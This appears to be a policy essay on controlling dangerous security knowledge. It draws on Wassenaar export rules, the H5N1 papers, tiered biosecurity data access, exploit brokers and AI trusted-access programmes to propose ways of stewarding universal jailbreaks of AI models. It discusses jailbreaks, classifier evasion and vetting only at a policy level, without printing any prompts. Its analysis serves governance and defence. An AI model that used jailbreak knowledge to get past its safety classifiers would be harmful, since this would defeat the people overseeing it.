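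*Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security …* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argued that the definition described techniques that programmers use every day. Microsoft's Detours library, for example, diverts a program from its normal course so that engineers can monitor and repair it while it runs. BlackICE, an early personal firewall, used the same technique to install itself on Windows.

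Anderson listed BlackICE among the products the controls did not cover, and was probably right. A firewall can change how Windows runs without hiding from monitoring tools or defeating protections, so it does not necessarily meet the definition's first condition. But if specialists disagreed about a firewall, an independent programmer without a lawyer would have struggled to classify a more ambiguous product.

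Bratus and colleagues made a more persuasive argument about automation. Researchers increasingly used programs that search for flaws and generate exploits automatically, to learn which flaws most urgently needed fixing. The controls exempted the exploits but covered the software that generates them, so researchers could share their results more freely than their tools.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration" software instead, which secretly sends people's data elsewhere without their informed permission. That would have tied the definition to the harm governments wanted to prevent. It would still have needed careful drafting, since permission depends on how someone uses a program as well as how it is built. An employer might install monitoring software openly on an office computer, while an abusive partner might hide the same software on someone's phone.

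### The response to the American draft

The American draft was stricter than the text it implemented. The Wassenaar lists exempt software that anyone can buy in a shop or download, which is why Anderson thought Metasploit was exempt. BIS proposed to deny the new category the usual American version of this exemption, and said that its controls covered products for testing a network's defences. It could also demand source code from applicants.

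BIS admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research. BIS later counted almost 300 comments, although the draft's web page lists 264. Commenters had three main complaints: the categories covered more than BIS intended, licensing would burden legitimate business, and the technology clause could cripple security research.

Google was among the objectors. Martin and Willis (2015), of Google, wrote that the company had paid more than $4 million to researchers around the world for finding flaws. eWeek quoted their warning of "a significant negative impact on the open security research community". The rule could also have affected people who never sent anything abroad, because American law can treat sharing controlled information with a foreign colleague in the United States as an export.

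Some supporters and opponents of the controls worked together. EFF published an article in May 2015 on the need to fight the American draft. In July, it signed the joint comments with Access and Human Rights Watch, which supported controls on surveillance products. The signatories asked BIS to restore the mass-market exemption and apply the technology clause only to government customers and to military or police uses. They also wanted a second draft before any final rule.

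BIS never put the 2015 draft into effect. The United States instead went back to the other Wassenaar members in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text.

### The changes of 2017

The members published three main changes in December 2017. They narrowed the wording about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which means directing it remotely. They excluded software designed only to deliver authorised updates. They exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed the protection for reporting flaws and for shutting down networks of hijacked computers.

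The third change solved the problem of the German company. Vulnerability disclosure now means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, so that it gets fixed. The exemption depends on who receives the information and why, not on what it contains. According to BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, a researcher doesn't need a licence to privately send a foreign company both an exploit and an explanation of how it works.

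BIS wrote that the exemption applies only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw or responding to the incident. A researcher would therefore need some other basis for sending detailed instructions for building an exploit to a colleague who is just curious about how it works. Warning people that a product contains a flaw needs no exemption, because the controls do not cover such warnings.

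### License Exception ACE

The United States adopted the revised controls in October 2021 through a Federal Register rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception's limits depend mainly on the recipient and the country. They are tightest for "Group D", the American list of countries that raise security or weapons-proliferation concerns or are under arms embargoes, which includes China and Russia.

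| Recipient | Terms of ACE in October 2021 |
|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country | ACE does not apply |
| A government body of a Group D country | ACE does not apply, with limited exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient in a Group D country of national-security concern or under an arms embargo | ACE applies for reporting flaws and responding to incidents; banks, insurers, health providers and American subsidiaries can also receive most intrusion-related items |
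| Most other recipients | ACE applies |

An exporter cannot use ACE if it knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without the owner's permission.

The limits on governments are broad because a "government end user" includes state-run research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf. BIS gave the example of a security professional who wants to train a partner company's defenders in a Group D country. The company's staff could receive the controlled material under ACE, but the trainer would need a licence if local officials and their technical consultants also attended.

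Exporters cannot use ACE to send controlled software to most Group D governments, even to report a flaw. The separate exemption for technology has no such limit, so a researcher can explain a flaw to a Chinese government body responsible for fixing it, but may need a licence to send the software that delivers the exploit.

The rule was due to take effect in January 2022, but BIS postponed it to 7 March, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). In May, BIS revised ACE and some definitions in response to comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

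### Why published information is free to leave the country

American export rules do not apply to published software and technology. The practical reason is that a licence cannot keep information from a foreign government that can read it on a website. Constitutional protection for publication is another reason to be cautious about restricting it.

An unpublished exploit can be easier to export than unpublished instructions for making one. Unpublished exploits fall under the export rules, but the controls on intrusion software do not cover them. BIS puts them in a residual category called EAR99, and items in that category usually need no licence unless the destination, recipient or intended use is restricted for another reason. Unpublished information on how to develop an exploit is a controlled item unless an exemption applies. Military exploits may fall under separate, stricter arms rules.

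The rules also restrict private sharing more than publication. Suppose a researcher wants to show a new attack method to a trusted colleague at a Chinese software company who has no role in fixing the flaw. Sending the method privately could require a licence, but posting it online for everyone would not. A researcher who wants to avoid a licence application therefore has a reason to publish the method, even if sharing it with one person would be safer.

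### What is known about the effects

The figures BIS published with the 2021 rule are forecasts. Using 2020 export data, it estimated that 120 shipments a year in existing product categories would newly need a licence, and another 50 in the new categories. It estimated that filling in these 170 applications would cost $2,520 a year, assuming each took about half an hour at $30 an hour.

This is a small number, but it leaves out the time exporters spend working out whether they need a licence. BIS expected about 1,010 shipments a year in the new categories to qualify for ACE, twenty times as many as would need a licence. But the law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), called ACE "highly fact-specific" and thought it would help with only a narrow subset of transactions.

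The rule and BIS's guidance both came out before the controls took effect, so they do not give figures for licences granted or refused, or evaluate whether the controls reduced sales of spyware to repressive governments. American licensing records could show only part of the effect on sales, since many of the companies the controls were aimed at are based elsewhere. Ruohonen and Kimppa note that a company refused permission in one country might be able to sell through a subsidiary in another, and that China and Israel were still outside the arrangement in 2019.

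The Hacking Team leak revealed customers in Azerbaijan, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan, among others, but a customer list does not show which sales took place after the new controls applied, so the leak does not settle the matter either. Anderson and the co-signing groups had asked BIS to set up a transparent process for assessing whether its rule worked. That process would have needed to track sales by companies inside and outside the arrangement, since a fall in licensed exports might only mean that customers had changed supplier.

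### Whether a definition for AI would do better

The existing definition of intrusion software probably does not cover jailbreaks, because a prompt in plain English is hardly software. Other parts of the definition arguably fit, since a safety classifier could count as a monitoring tool and a harmful answer as information extracted from a computer. A program that automatically generates and sends jailbreak prompts would be a harder case.

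If a government instead wrote a new rule restricting unpublished information that helps someone jailbreak an AI model, the rule would cover a prompt sold to a criminal. It would also cover a bounty report to Anthropic, a warning to another developer with the same weakness, and the examples defenders use to retrain a classifier. All four could contain the same text, so the rule would have the same problem as the technology clause.

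The Wassenaar controls exempt the attack itself and cover the equipment around it, an approach that would work badly for jailbreaks. Government spyware needs a console, a means of delivery and regular updates. Anderson thought this made the controls easier to enforce, because sellers stay in contact with their customers and can notice if a product has moved. Someone with a working jailbreak prompt only has to paste it into a chat window. Exempting the prompt would leave the most dangerous item uncontrolled, and controlling the tools that generate prompts would burden the researchers who use them to test models.

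A more promising approach is to define the restricted material by the harm it enables, as Bratus and colleagues wanted to do for spyware. A rule could cover only universal jailbreaks that produce detailed help with biological weapons, much as the bounty programmes do. This would leave most jailbreak research unrestricted, but the rule would still cover the report that a developer needs to fix the problem. It would therefore need an exemption based on the recipient and purpose, like the one that the Wassenaar members added in 2017.

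That exemption would only partly suit AI models. It protects information sent to people who can fix a flaw or coordinate the fix, but nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. It would also leave out independent researchers who study why jailbreaks work but are not responsible for fixing any particular model. Vetted access is supposed to help these researchers, among others, so the rule would need another way to approve them.

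An exemption for published material would also be hard to apply. Many jailbreaks combine techniques that are already public, so regulators would have to decide whether a new combination counted as published. Even if it did not, the person who found it could escape the rule by posting it.

A voluntary scheme can work with a vaguer definition than a law can. A laboratory that is too cautious with its own findings may slow down other people's research, but it does not leave them wondering whether sending an email is illegal. This advantage shrinks when the laboratory binds outsiders by contract. OpenAI's biology bounty, for example, has used an NDA that covers all findings and communications, so it does not have to define which information is dangerous.

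## Setting levels of access: what biosecurity has tried

Once the designers of a scheme have chosen what to restrict, they must decide how much of it each kind of reader may see. In 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to print the results of bird flu experiments without the methods, which would go only to people who needed them. Nobody found a workable way to limit the methods to those people, and within months the board recommended publication. In 2025, Microsoft and a small non-profit set up such a system for a different biological hazard. Two proposals from early 2026 would apply similar levels of access to pathogen data and to AI tools for biology.

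### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but more than half of those known to have caught it have died. The World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths by May 2012, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a briefing for the US Congress.

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The US government had funded both. The work answered the important question of whether H5N1 could ever spread easily among mammals, but it might also help someone start a pandemic. American select-agent rules governed the handling of the virus, but the journals *Science* and *Nature* were free to print the papers in full.

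The government sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of scientists, lawyers and security specialists. Eight members received the manuscripts by courier in October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. The rest of the board soon joined the review, which took five and a half weeks.

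The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members called this "unprecedented" for the life sciences in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Under this plan, the public would have learned that the danger existed and roughly what it was, and vetted scientists would also have received the method. The government accepted the advice in December and said it was working on secure access to the details for people with a legitimate need.

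Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported that *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, provided the government created such a system. The government had no existing system to build on. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported the frustration of Steinbruner, a researcher who had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and realised then that the government would need a way to distribute such information.

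### Why selective sharing failed

The WHO brought 22 people together in Geneva in February 2012 to find a practical solution. They had to settle who would qualify for the full papers, which organisation would decide, how to deliver the papers securely, and whether the recipients could keep them secret. They concluded that they could not solve these problems in the time available, and that the journals should eventually publish everything.

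Part of the difficulty was that many of the laboratories that monitor flu around the world could have used the findings to watch for dangerous changes in the virus. Each additional laboratory that received the details would have made them harder to keep secret.

There may also have been little left to protect. The experiments used well-known methods, so some participants thought a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. Richard Ebright, a biodefence expert who wanted stricter oversight of such research, told Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers.

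Secrecy could have made flu harder to monitor. Under an agreement WHO members adopted in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Gottron and Shea warn that some of these countries might have seen restricting the results as a breach of the agreement and become less willing to send samples.

Export law was another obstacle because it normally exempts basic research only while scientists share their results openly, as WUTC's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains. The two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to limit distribution. The NSABB then needed American and Dutch export licences to show the revised manuscripts to foreign experts at its next meeting, and the experts had to return their paper copies. As with the controls on intrusion software, the law made publishing the research easier than sharing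 it with a few people.

Most of the people in Geneva were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, so they were not neutral about publication. American officials did want selective sharing to work, but Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said in AFP's *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012) that many of them had worked very hard on a mechanism and met "all kinds of difficulties".

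### How the board reversed itself

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. Board member Michael Imperiale told WUTC that the government had by then ruled out sharing the details with only some people, which left full publication or none as the only options.

The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence on how H5N1 was evolving in the wild suggested that the findings would help with monitoring. Secrecy might also harm cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research, and doubted that existing monitoring was good enough for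 the benefits to arrive soon.

The reversal is weak evidence that the first recommendation was wrong, because the board had lost its preferred option as well as learned new facts. Both the majority and the dissenters still wanted a way to give sensitive findings to selected people. CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reported that one dissenter, Michael Osterholm, wrote that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript".

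The Dutch government kept its export restrictions for some weeks after the American decision, but both papers were in print by the end of June. The editors of *Nature* went further than the board and decided not to consider removing key details from a paper, or limiting access to those details, in future.

### The Paraphrase Project

*Science* took a different view thirteen years later. Companies that make DNA to order check each order for sequences that encode dangerous proteins or come from dangerous pathogens. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing a workshop case study found a weakness in these checks. AI protein-design software could rewrite a toxic protein's sequence so that it looked unfamiliar, but the protein might still work. The researchers called this paraphrasing.

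*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested the weakness at scale. The researchers used openly available design software to produce variants of proteins of concern, then ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use, and thousands got through. They worked with four commercial DNA companies to update the screening software, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep their function. The tests took place entirely on computers, so they do not show how many of the variants would have been toxic.

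The researchers treated the weakness like a zero-day vulnerability in software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with companies and biosecurity organisations to find the weaknesses and develop fixes, which screening providers around the world then adopted. The researchers published in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after they began.

Even after the fix, releasing the code and the lists of variants could help someone search for gaps in the screening. Microsoft consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full transparency so that researchers could reproduce and extend the work, and others wanted restraint. The compromise was to publish the paper openly and give the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.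 A request for access has four steps.

1. The researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material.

2. A committee of biosecurity experts checks that the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.

3. IBBIS matches the request to one of several tiers. The lowest holds low-risk summaries, the middle holds sensitive technical data, and the highest holds the most critical software.

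4. The researcher signs an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, and then receives it.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides. Microsoft gives no date or test for declassifying it, so the scheme may fall short of Navaie's standard that every restriction should carry a date or condition for review. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation takes over. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment of unstated size to pay for storage and access permanently.

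That money matters because vetting has running costs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes an unnamed small organisation whose circumstances match those of IBBIS. The organisation expected to spend staff time checking every applicant, and possibly to pay lawyers to draft the agreements and deal with export controls. If an AI laboratory handed its jailbreaks to a volunteer group without a budget, the group would probably be slow to decide who could see them.

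There appears to be no public count of how many researchers have applied to IBBIS or how many it has approved, so it is hard to tell whether the scheme gives researchers access to the material or, in practice, mainly keeps it secret. Figures on applications, refusals and waiting times would help, and IBBIS could publish them without revealing anything sensitive.

The scheme also had an easier task than the NSABB. The people who most needed the Paraphrase material were probably a fairly small group who build and test screening software, and many of them had the fix before the paper came out. The bird flu findings, by contrast, were useful to health laboratories in many countries, including some that had delicate relations with the United States. Microsoft's researchers also chose a steward before publishing, whereas the American government tried to create one after the two bird flu papers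 were already finished.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

IBBIS manages the output of one study, while *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a whole category of data because AI models can learn dangerous skills from it.

Some early evidence suggests that the data make a difference. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But when other researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting sequences from such viruses that it had not seen. Leaving data out therefore offers little protection if anyone can download both the model and the data. Jassi Pannu, a senior author of the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have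 access to such data but "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the scheme. The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. Each level keeps most of the precautions of the level below and adds more.

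| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; most biological data belongs here | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts or escape detection | Accredited identity, physical security keys, watermarks |
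| BDL-3 | What helps human viruses to spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use, within a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

In the secure environments, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading the data as usual, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already use one such system, OpenSAFELY, to analyse patient records. Training a large AI model inside a secure environment would need far more computing power, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can take part.

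Some of the other controls are still immature. Watermarks may not survive editing, and decoy data could mislead honest researchers. The levels are also based on the assumption that a model learns more about danger from experiments on how viruses behave than from genetic sequences alone. Some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from sequences, and if that approach generalises well, the boundaries between levels will have to move. Yassif, of NTI, considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to cover other data too.

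Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit the burden on research. The rules would cover only new data, so nobody would have to withdraw data that is already public. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write specific definitions, naming families of viruses and quantities of data, so scientists would not have to interpret a vague standard. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the decision within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body.

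The guaranteed review time and the right of appeal respond to past complaints. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, committees decide who may see human genetic data. Their decisions can take months, and a refusal is hard or impossible to appeal. *New NIH security rules for genomic data sets are slowing research* (Michelman, 2026) reports that more recent rules are also slowing research and leading scientists to look for workarounds. Bloomfield and colleagues do not say how many days their reviews should take, which may matter more than any other detail.

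### Matching identity checks to risk

Carter and Butchello deal with finished AI tools. They interviewed people involved in six existing or planned access schemes, then consulted 15 further experts and held a workshop. Their framework bases the strictness of checks on how dangerous the tool is and whether users get a copy of it or send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model that stays on its owner's computers.

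| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many forms of life but lacks experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
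| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens and new experiments on them | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

An automated check of an email address or phone number and evidence of a relevant affiliation are enough for an "identifiable, legitimate user". If access also requires a reason, the checker might hold a video call or ask for government identification, and would look for publications or other links to science. If access requires a specific project, the checker would examine grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the work. These are suggestions, and the decisions still depend on someone's judgement.

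The API column is the most useful part of the framework. The owner of a hosted model can watch for unusual requests, keep safeguards in place and cut off users, none of which is possible once someone has downloaded the model. The owner can therefore admit more people with lighter checks. An API also helps researchers who lack the computers or skills to run the model themselves.

Carter and Butchello worry that tests of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over newcomers and scientists in poorer countries. They want checkers to be flexible, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make the decision instead of an automated system. That flexibility conflicts with the aim of Bloomfield and colleagues, who want objective rules so that officials treat similar cases alike. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces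 the same conflict with an AI platform it is building for future pandemics. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, promise clear criteria set in advance, but also report advice that judgements about trusted users should depend on context.

Researchers may have little reason to adopt a tiered-access framework. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Stephen Turner of the University of Virginia expects most university promotion committees to give no credit for a restricted release, which also costs money to maintain. He writes from experience of such committees, which took years to recognise open-source software as an achievement.

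### Would these controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

A month later, Turner asked in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) how the data levels would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March.

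The genome would probably have been BDL-1, which need not have caused much delay. GISAID, a database of flu and other viral genomes, already requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Turner is concerned about the experiments that followed, on how mutations affected the virus's ability to enter cells and evade antibodies. He thinks much of that data would have been BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

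Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions on pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak. But Turner points out that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be. An expert panel would have had to decide before there was enough evidence, and the decision might have been needed before the panel had first met.

The other safeguards would have helped less. Because the rules cover only new data, older research on coronaviruses would have stayed open, but every measurement of the new virus would have counted as new. A right of appeal can correct a bad refusal, but only after a delay. How much a guaranteed review time helps depends on how long it is. Biohub, which runs a platform of AI models for biology, tells applicants in its *Request for Research Access* (2026) that approval to work with restricted terms or sequences may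 take up to 30 days. A 30-day wait starting on 10 January would have used up about half the time before the WHO's declaration.

In this thought experiment, the delay would have varied. A vaccine company that was already accredited might have received the data quickly. The scientists nearest to the first cases, who may have the most urgent need for it, might not have been accredited.

Turner wants a fast exception that does not rely on a committee's deliberations. One possibility is to agree in advance on a trigger, such as confirmed spread of a new virus between people, that would lift the restrictions unless the panel objected. The trigger would need careful design, because the panel could not recall data that people had already downloaded if it changed its mind.

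### What carries over to jailbreaks

The clearest lesson from the bird flu papers is to have a steward, a review committee and a budget ready before anyone makes a dangerous finding. AI developers could arrange this now for universal jailbreaks that get models to help with dangerous biology. They could also follow the Paraphrase Project, which gave the details first to people who could fix the weakness and later let vetted researchers apply for them. But a fix would not reach copies of open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

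Secure environments and APIs could let more people use attack knowledge without giving it to them. A steward could keep a collection of working jailbreaks, run a researcher's new safety classifier against them and report only the percentage it caught. A developer might even retrain a classifier inside the environment. Researchers who want to understand why a particular jailbreak works would have to read it, so they would need a higher tier of access with stricter checks, much as NTI asks more of people who want a full model.

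An emergency rule would also be useful for cases where criminals are already using a jailbreak, because secrecy then protects less and other developers need the details at once. The steward should know in advance whom to tell and have legal permission to tell them.

Controls on supply are poorly suited to knowledge of attacks on AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues think data restrictions are promising partly because biological data is expensive to produce and takes expertise, but many jailbreaks are easy to find, so outsiders could replace whatever a scheme withheld. The Geneva group's doubt about redaction applies here too, because a skilled reader may be able to reconstruct a prompt from a description of its class.

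A large pathogen dataset is easier to protect than a jailbreak because stealing it means copying many files, which download limits and monitoring can block or detect. A jailbreak may be only a few paragraphs long, and a recipient can photograph it or remember the idea. The technical controls that Bloomfield and colleagues add at higher levels would therefore protect jailbreaks less well, and a scheme would have to rely more on choosing its recipients carefully.

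NTI's checks would also exclude some of the people best at finding attacks on AI models. Publications, grants and a university address are reasonable evidence that someone is a biologist, but an independent jailbreaker may have none of them. A steward could instead accept a record of responsibly reporting attacks to developers, although a newcomer would not have one.

Waiting times for access to jailbreaks would have to be shorter than those in biology. A virus's properties can stay relevant for decades, but Anthropic has revised a classifier in several weeks. A researcher who waits 30 days for a jailbreak may receive one that no longer works on the model they wanted to study. For the same reason, a steward should review restrictions on jailbreak prompts more often than those on pathogen data. The steward should keep any dangerous biological answers under a separate rule.

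## Checking who is asking: exploit brokers and trusted-access programmes

Any access level stricter than "public" requires someone to check applicants. Exploit brokers have had to judge strangers for about twenty years, because they resell zero-day exploits to customers who want to break into phones and computers. AI developers faced the same problem in 2026, when they began giving selected people access to models with strong hacking abilities. Brokers mostly expect outsiders to trust their checks. The developers publish detailed admission rules but reveal little about the results.

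### How a broker's sale works

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes the trade from the seller's side. Miller, a security researcher, had tried to sell two exploits and had some success with one. A sale has roughly five stages.

1. Submission. The researcher tells the broker which product the exploit attacks and what it achieves. This is already risky, because an expert who knows the product and the type of flaw may be able to find it without paying. Three buying programmes that Miller examined wanted the full details before they would make an offer.

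2. Testing. The broker confirms that the exploit works reliably. Miller suggested a way to prove this without giving the exploit away: the two sides meet, the buyer installs fresh software on the seller's computer, and the seller breaks into it and takes the computer home. He admitted that this was slow and expensive.

3. Rights. Exclusive sales fetch the most money. But the researcher still knows about the flaw afterwards, and the buyer would struggle to prove that the researcher had sold it twice.

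4. Payment. Buyers often pay in instalments, so that they can stop if the software's maker fixes the flaw early. Hacking Team, the Italian spyware company, agreed to pay a Russian researcher $45,000 in this way in 2013.

5. Choice of customer. The broker decides who gets the exploit, and the researcher has little control over it from then on.

The first four stages protect the buyer and seller from each other, but only the choice of customer protects the people whose phones might be hacked with the exploit.

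### What brokers say about their customers

Miller wrote that a researcher could struggle to verify a buyer's intentions. Sellers often had to approach contacts one by one and might end up dealing with a stranger. They were also in a hurry, because an exploit could lose all its value overnight if someone else published the flaw. Sales at the top of the market usually took one to two months, which left time for some checking, but a lone researcher had few ways to do it.

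A broker could do this work on the researcher's behalf. In an undated account of its exploit business, the American security firm Netragard wrote that any broker who does not thoroughly vet customers "is operating irresponsibly", and also that what customers do with the exploits "is none of our business". The two statements are compatible only if vetting covers who the customer is but not what the customer plans to do.

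Netragard thought customers had a good reason not to misuse exploits. If they put one into malware, antivirus companies would capture the malware and identify the flaw, and the software's maker would fix it. This argument is fair for malware that spreads widely, but much weaker for spyware that a government plants on a few dissidents' phones, where the exploit may go unnoticed for a long time.

Other brokers describe their customers by location. Zerodium, founded in 2015, said on its website that it sold to government institutions, mainly in Europe and North America. Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, told TechCrunch in 2024 that it followed American sanctions and would not sell to countries such as Iran, Russia and Syria. Neither company published a customer list, so a researcher considering a sale had to rely on the companies' own statements.

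### What the Hacking Team emails revealed

The security researcher Vlad Tsyrklevich used the emails and invoices leaked from Hacking Team in July 2015 to reconstruct the company's dealings with its exploit suppliers. Much of the correspondence he described was about price, reliability and exclusive rights.

Netragard's policy was to sell only to buyers in the United States. Hacking Team, based in Milan, at first dealt with Netragard through Cicom USA, an American company that resold Hacking Team's spyware. The policy did not keep the exploit in the United States because it restricted only where the first buyer was based. Netragard relaxed the policy in March 2015, and its founder, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team in an email that Netragard understood who Hacking Team's customers were and was comfortable working with the company directly.

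Those customers had included Sudan's intelligence service, although Hacking Team's published policy ruled out sales to governments blacklisted by the United Nations, the European Union or the United States. A supplier could have found warnings without leaked documents, because in February 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had named Sudan and Ethiopia among the suspected users of the spyware.

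Netragard closed its exploit business within weeks of the leak. Desautels wrote that the breach had proved the firm could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers. He also wrote that the firm had not known about Hacking Team's questionable customers. The March email makes that harder to believe, though Netragard may have relied on what Hacking Team told it. His point about vetting probably holds for any broker that sells to a reseller. The broker can check the reseller, but the reseller's customers will use the exploit, and the reseller has strong commercial reasons to keep their identities secret.

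### When the broker is the one to check

Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg, also selects its customers by country. TechCrunch reported in September 2023 that it was offering up to $20 million for exploits against iPhones and Android phones, and that it advertised the end user as a country outside NATO. Its website said it sold only to Russian companies and government bodies. Operation Zero may well check its buyers carefully, but a Western researcher told only that they were "vetted" would not learn which country they were from, the most important fact about them.

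A broker can also mislead people about itself. In July 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) investigated IRIS C2, a Virginia company that advertised payouts of $10,000 to $7 million for exploits. Contracting and incorporation records linked the company to Jack Burkman, a lobbyist, and his associate Jacob Wohl. Both had pleaded guilty to felony telecommunications fraud in 2022. They had also run an AI lobbying company under false names, and some of its employees learned who they were only after leaving.

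Wohl said that Burkman was not involved in running IRIS C2 day to day, that the company had about 40 employees, and that it had federal contracts he was not free to discuss. The company behind IRIS C2 was registered as a federal contractor, but Krebs on Security found no sign of direct government contracts. A researcher who had checked only the registration would have been reassured. Finding the owners required a search of public records, which is a modest effort for a researcher about to give a stranger something worth millions.

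The organisation that holds a collection of jailbreaks would need the same scrutiny. Researchers would be sending it their most dangerous findings, so they should be able to see who owns it, who funds it and who receives the material.

### Who may use the hacking models

The AI developers' programmes restrict a capability rather than information. Members get a model that refuses fewer requests for help with hacking. But like the brokers, the developers have to tell defenders from attackers who want the same thing, and they have written down how they try to do it.

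Anthropic started by choosing members itself. In April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, through Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before gaining access. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders could not judge the selection.

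Choosing well-known organisations avoids most of the difficulty of vetting strangers, but it leaves out almost everyone. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need such tools. In October, it opened three levels of access to applicants (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The terms below come from its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

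| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, confirming flaws, responding to incidents | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Also proof of experience in security testing | Also permission to test critical systems |
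| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None; the US government takes part in the review |

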